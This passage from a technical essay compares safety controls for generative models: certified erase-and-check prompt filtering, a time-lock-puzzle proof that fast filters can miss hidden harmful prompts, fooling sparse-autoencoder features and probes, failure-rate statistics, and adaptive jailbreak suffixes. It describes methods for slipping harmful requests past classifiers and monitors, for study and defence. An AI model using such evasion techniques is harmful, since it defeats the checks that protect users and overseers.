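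Their results on Llama 3.1 8B are mixed. The researchers tested six behaviours with 50 prompts each. They report that the filter generally helps, but they compare the best of four filter settings with a single unfiltered result. With the same setting for all six behaviours, filtering changed the average success of the difference of means by −0.7 to +3.7 percentage points, depending on the setting, and lowered the average success of the probe at every setting. For refusal, the unfiltered difference of means raised the share of desired answers by 34 percentage points, more than any filtered version did.

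## What each kind of control guarantees

People use the word "guarantee" for three things. A proof shows that a statement holds for every input of a stated kind, including untested ones. A measured failure rate is how often a control failed on one set of prompts, and its uncertainty depends on the size of that set. A fact about the mechanism describes what the control does whenever it runs, such as subtracting a vector, but not what the resulting picture or answer will contain.

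With a negative prompt, classifier-free guidance guarantees that the sampler subtracts s − 1 times the negative prediction at every step, where s is the guidance scale. It doesn't guarantee that the finished picture is free of nudity, and the only evidence on that is the measured rate of nudity in its pictures. Takagi and Sugiyama's reweighting method does come with a proof that its pictures approach a stated distribution as their number grows, but the unwanted concept is only made rarer in that distribution, not eliminated.

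### Certified prompt checking

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest proof of safety, which applies to prompt classifiers for language models. Its procedure, erase-and-check, handles attacks that add tokens, such as a nonsense suffix, to an otherwise unchanged harmful request. It deletes the last token of the prompt, then the last two, and so on up to d tokens. It runs a classifier on the full prompt and every shortened version, and labels the prompt harmful if the classifier flags any of them.

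Suppose the classifier flags a request P, and an attacker adds a suffix of at most d tokens. One of the shortened versions is then exactly P, so the procedure must flag the attack, whatever tokens the attacker chose. For any set of harmful requests, this gives

detection rate with up to d added tokens ≥ detection rate on the original requests

The researchers could therefore certify their system without attacking it. A classifier based on the language model Llama 2 recognised 92% of 520 harmful requests, and DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task, recognised 100% of 120. Without the procedure, a search attack needed only 12 added tokens to reduce DistilBERT's detection rate to zero.

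The right-hand side of the inequality is still a measured rate. Zero failures in 120 requests is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, and the rate could be higher for requests from another source. The proof guarantees only that added tokens can't make the result worse than on the plain requests.

The amount of computation depends on where the attacker may put the tokens. For a 20-token input and d = 6, the procedure checks 7 versions if the added tokens all come at the end, 106 if they form one block anywhere in the prompt, and 60,460 if they may be scattered. With DistilBERT, Kumar and colleagues could check a prompt in 0.3 seconds when allowing for a block of 30 tokens, but needed 28 seconds when allowing for six scattered tokens. Each extra version also adds a chance of a false alarm. DistilBERT still passed at least 98% of safe prompts, while Llama 2's accuracy dropped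 faster.

Checking only a random 30% of the shortened versions took less than 0.03 seconds and caught over 90% of the attacks in a test. That measured rate is good, but the proof no longer applies, because the system may skip the one version that equals P.

The certificate doesn't cover paraphrases, euphemisms or translations, since none of the shortened versions then equals the original request. It also doesn't cover a role-play introduction longer than d tokens. It would help little with the image attacks described earlier. Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion construct whole prompts, so deleting tokens may not uncover a recognisable request. Deleting tokens could remove the five that UnlearnDiffAtk adds to the start of a prompt, but the classifier would still have to flag the prompt without them, and most I2P prompts look innocent as text.

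### Prompts that a fast filter can't recognise

A better classifier would extend the certificate to more requests, but prompt filters have limits. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that some language models have harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from innocent ones. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.

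The puzzle in the proof is to compute

r^(2^t) mod n, where n = p · q

The numbers p and q are primes that only the puzzle's creator knows. In a small example, p = 7, q = 11, n = 7 · 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. Someone who knows only n has to start from 2 and square ten times, taking the remainder modulo 77 each time: 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16. The creator knows the primes and can first reduce the exponent 2^10 = 1,024 to its remainder modulo (7 − 1)(11 − 1) = 60, which is 4. The answer is then 2^4 = 16, which is a short calculation. When the primes are very large, there is no known way to recover them from n fast enough to use the shortcut.

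An attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's solution and combines it with the puzzle to get a string that looks random. The attacker then uses this string in place of the random numbers that a text generator needs to choose each word. The resulting prompt reads like the generator's usual innocent text. The model in the proof recovers the string from the word choices, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter with much less computing time can't solve the puzzle, so it can't detect the request.

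The result is compatible with erase-and-check, whose certificate covers only requests that the classifier already recognises. It doesn't show that any existing model has such prompts. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their constructed model's behaviour may be contrived, and an ordinary model would not be expected to decode messages from word choices. They reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones. The coded answers that got past Anthropic's output classifier relied on a milder form of the same advantage, since the model could interpret something the classifier could not.

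The proof covers filters that are much faster than the model and don't have full access to its internals. The paper describes the speed difference as realistic because a filter as capable as the model could replace it. If the model cooperates with the attacker through a secret or public key, the result extends to every polynomial-time filter, including filters slower than the model. A probe or sparse-feature gate in a late layer reads activations the model has already computed, so the proof neither rules it out nor shows that it works. A gate on an image generator's text embedding runs before the denoiser starts, so it is closer to an ordinary prompt filter.

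Ball and colleagues prove a similar limit for output filters, but only for harm that is hard to recognise, such as a business plan that subtly excludes certain customers. They note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to determine. Nudity in a picture is much closer to the easy case, and NudeNet and the Stable Diffusion safety checker make mistakes because they are weak detectors, not because of a cryptographic limit.

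### What zeroing a feature ensures

Steering comes with an exact fact about the mechanism. An autoencoder splits an activation into an offset, a sum of features and a reconstruction error e:

x = b_pre + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + e

Setting feature j to zero and keeping the error gives

x_new = x − z_j d_j

The control removes the feature's contribution at that layer, whatever the prompt was. If a harmless request activates none of the selected features, x_new equals x, so with the same random numbers the model produces exactly the output it would have produced without the control. Neither a plain negative prompt nor the constant shift in Concept Steerers guarantees this.

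The algebra doesn't ensure that the concept is gone, because later layers don't read features one at a time. If a later layer measures the activation along some direction v, it receives

v · x_new = v · b_pre + (v · d_i) z_i summed over the other features + v · e

In the toy example, zeroing the nudity feature moves the nude prompt from (2.6, 0.8) to (2.06, 0.08). If a later layer uses the second coordinate to detect nudity, a tenth of the original signal remains, all of it from the reconstruction error of (0.16, 0.08). The other active feature, "person", contributes nothing to this coordinate, but in a real autoencoder many features overlap with the direction the later layer uses, and several may represent parts of the same concept. The reconstruction error isn't negligible in practice either.

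Later layers can also restore what the edit removed. In a U-Net, every later cross-attention block uses the prompt again, and the next denoising step starts from a picture that may already contain traces of the concept. Xiahou and colleagues describe concepts as spread across several of these blocks and changing during denoising. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* argues that editing the text encoder may not be enough once a harmful concept is attached to parts of the picture.

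Most of the image methods set features well below zero, which makes up for some of this leftover signal. But we can say exactly only how far a negative setting moves the activation, and the effect on later layers has to be measured.

### Small changes that switch a feature off

Zeroing a feature does nothing if the feature was already inactive, so this control depends heavily on how reliably features respond. The encoder turns gradual responses into on or off. In the toy autoencoder, a disguised prompt at (2.0, 0.16) has a nudity value of 0.1, but the value is zero at (2.0, 0.08), a shift of only 4% of the vector's length.

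Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether small text changes could alter sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. They used a search algorithm to replace or add a single token in a short text, then read the features at the last token. The search succeeded about 90% of the time when it tried to switch off chosen features. When it tried to change the whole set of active features, only 20–30% of the original set remained.

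The models' activations still contained the original meaning. After the changes, the miss rate of a linear probe trained to recognise harmful requests rose by at most 2.3 percentage points. Li and colleagues conclude that sparse features may be unsuitable for monitoring a model unless someone finds a way to remove the noise. These results support using probes, but the comparison is uneven because the search targeted only the features. An attack aimed at the probe might also have succeeded.

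Ordinary rewording does much less damage. Replacing one word with a synonym changed about 30% of the active features, but it never switched any of the individually chosen features on or off. A well-chosen feature may therefore rarely fail by accident, but someone with access to the model and its autoencoder can easily make it fail. An attacker also needs the model to carry out the harmful request after such a change, and the study doesn't show whether it would. A gate that averages many features over all tokens, like the one by Ding and colleagues, should also be harder to fool with one token than a gate that relies on a single feature.

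If a concept is hard to suppress, training another autoencoder may not help. *SALVE* (2025), a study of classification networks, trained ten autoencoders that differed only in their random starting points and the order of the training data. Each learned different features, but suppression had nearly the same effect in all ten, and the same classes resisted it most. The resistance therefore seems to come largely from the underlying network. Measured suppression rates may also hold up after retraining, even if the individual features do not.

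### Weight edits, and who can switch a control off

A weight edit applies to every request and needs no separate module at run time. Like setting a feature to zero, however, it doesn't guarantee that the model has lost the concept. The attack UnlearnDiffAtk, for example, still recovered nudity from ConceptPrune's pruned model in most cases.

Weight edits differ from the other controls mainly in who can undo them, since deleting an added module doesn't reverse them.

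| Control | What the mechanism ensures | Attackers in the tests | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative prompt | The sampler subtracts a fixed multiple of one prediction | Mostly fixed adversarial prompts | The user if the software allows it, otherwise the service; anyone with the weights |
| Safety classifier | The user never receives what it blocks | Fixed prompts, automated searches and paid attackers; a proof covers added tokens | The service; anyone with the weights |
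| Sparse-feature steering | The activation at one layer changes by a known vector | Mostly fixed prompts, some adaptive searches | The service; anyone with the weights |
| Weight edit | The changed weights apply to every request | Fixed prompts and adaptive searches | Anyone who retrains the weights or finds an unedited copy |

For a classifier, the second column assumes that the system refuses whatever it flags, which SafeGuider doesn't always do.

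### Three failures in 151 prompts

None of the mechanisms in the table ensures a particular failure rate, so developers have to measure it. Kim and Ghadiyaram report that 1.99% of P4D prompts produced nudity with Concept Steerers, which is three failures in 151 prompts. The second decimal place suggests more precision than three events can provide. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for small counts, gives a range of plausible true rates:

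(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With 3 failures in 151 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 0.7% to 5.7%. That would mean about 7,000 to 57,000 failures in a million similar prompts.

The plain negative prompt failed on 24% of the P4D prompts, with an interval of about 18% to 31%, so the steerer's lead over it is very unlikely to be due to chance. TraSCE failed on six prompts, with an interval of 1.8% to 8.4%. That interval overlaps so much with the steerer's that the test can't show which of the two is better.

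The 151 prompts came from attacks on two other defences, but the calculation treats them as a random sample of the prompts that matter. The interval therefore covers only the chance variation from drawing these prompts rather than others like them. It doesn't account for NudeNet's mistakes or for a different kind of attack, and adding more prompts of the same kind would narrow the interval without fixing either problem.

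### Ten tries with the same prompt

A rate per picture can also mislead someone who wants to know what a persistent user will get. SafeDIG's rate on Flux was about 11.5% per picture. If each of ten pictures had this chance of being unsafe, independently of the others, the chance of at least one unsafe picture would be

1 − (1 − 0.115)^10 ≈ 0.71

In the SafeDIG study, only 38% of prompts produced an unsafe picture within ten tries, but the average across all prompts was 1.15 unsafe pictures. The failures therefore cluster on certain prompts, which averaged about three unsafe pictures in ten tries.

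Unsafe pictures also cluster on certain prompts when no control is used. Without any control, 24.7% of pictures were unsafe. If each try were independent, 94% of prompts would produce at least one unsafe picture in ten tries, but only 54% did, with an average of 4.6 unsafe pictures each. SafeDIG therefore reduced both the number of affected prompts and the number of unsafe pictures per affected prompt. Some of the clustering may also come from the detectors, if they repeatedly flag a harmless style as unsafe.

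Clustering helps ordinary users, since most prompts produced no unsafe pictures. But an attacker who finds a prompt that produces them can reuse and share it, and will then see a failure rate closer to 30% than to 11.5%.

### Transferred attacks can't establish robustness

An adaptive attacker can try every prompt on a published list and then keep searching. The failure rate under a transferred attack is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, and testing more prompts of the same kind can't establish an upper bound.

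A defence can fail far more often against attacks adapted to it than its original tests suggested. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes attacks on 12 well-known defences for language models, using people and automated searches that adapted to each defence. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had reported rates near zero. Defences that read internal activations need such tests too. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites attacks that search for ways to get a harmful answer while keeping the activations harmless-looking, and treats adaptive testing as a condition for credible claims.

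Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested one defence against both kinds of attack. They replaced a language model's activations at one layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, without changing any feature. The attack searched for a 20-token suffix that would make the model answer harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers, and all columns except the first are for the model with the autoencoder.

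| Model | Unprotected, attacked directly | Plain requests | Transferred suffixes | Adaptive suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.2 | 8.3 | 7.1 | 23.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.3 | 1.8 | 9.2 | 38.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 74.8 | 33.5 | 38.5 | 41.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 53.2 | 16.1 | 9.6 | 16.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5 | 26.1 | 22.5 | 14.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.1 | 10.1 | 18.1 | 5.5 |

On Gemma 2 9B with the autoencoder, the transferred attack almost always failed, but the adaptive attack succeeded four times as often, so testing only the transferred attack would overstate the protection. The adaptive attack still succeeded only half as often as a direct attack on the unprotected model, so the defence makes this particular search harder. Across all six models, transferred suffixes succeeded 17.5% of the time and adaptive ones 23.2%.

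An adaptive test doesn't give an upper bound on attack success either. On the two Llama models, the adaptive suffixes succeeded less often than the transferred ones, and less often than plain requests with no suffix. An attacker could have left the suffix out, so the low rates reflect a poor search. Saiyed and colleagues found that the autoencoder slowed the search on Llama 3.1 8B, leaving it further from its goal than on the unprotected model.

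They also tripled the number of search steps and report that the defence held. However, they optimised these suffixes on the unprotected model, so there is no particular reason to expect a longer search to find a way past an autoencoder that isn't in that model. A longer search against the protected model itself would test robustness, but they don't report its success rate.
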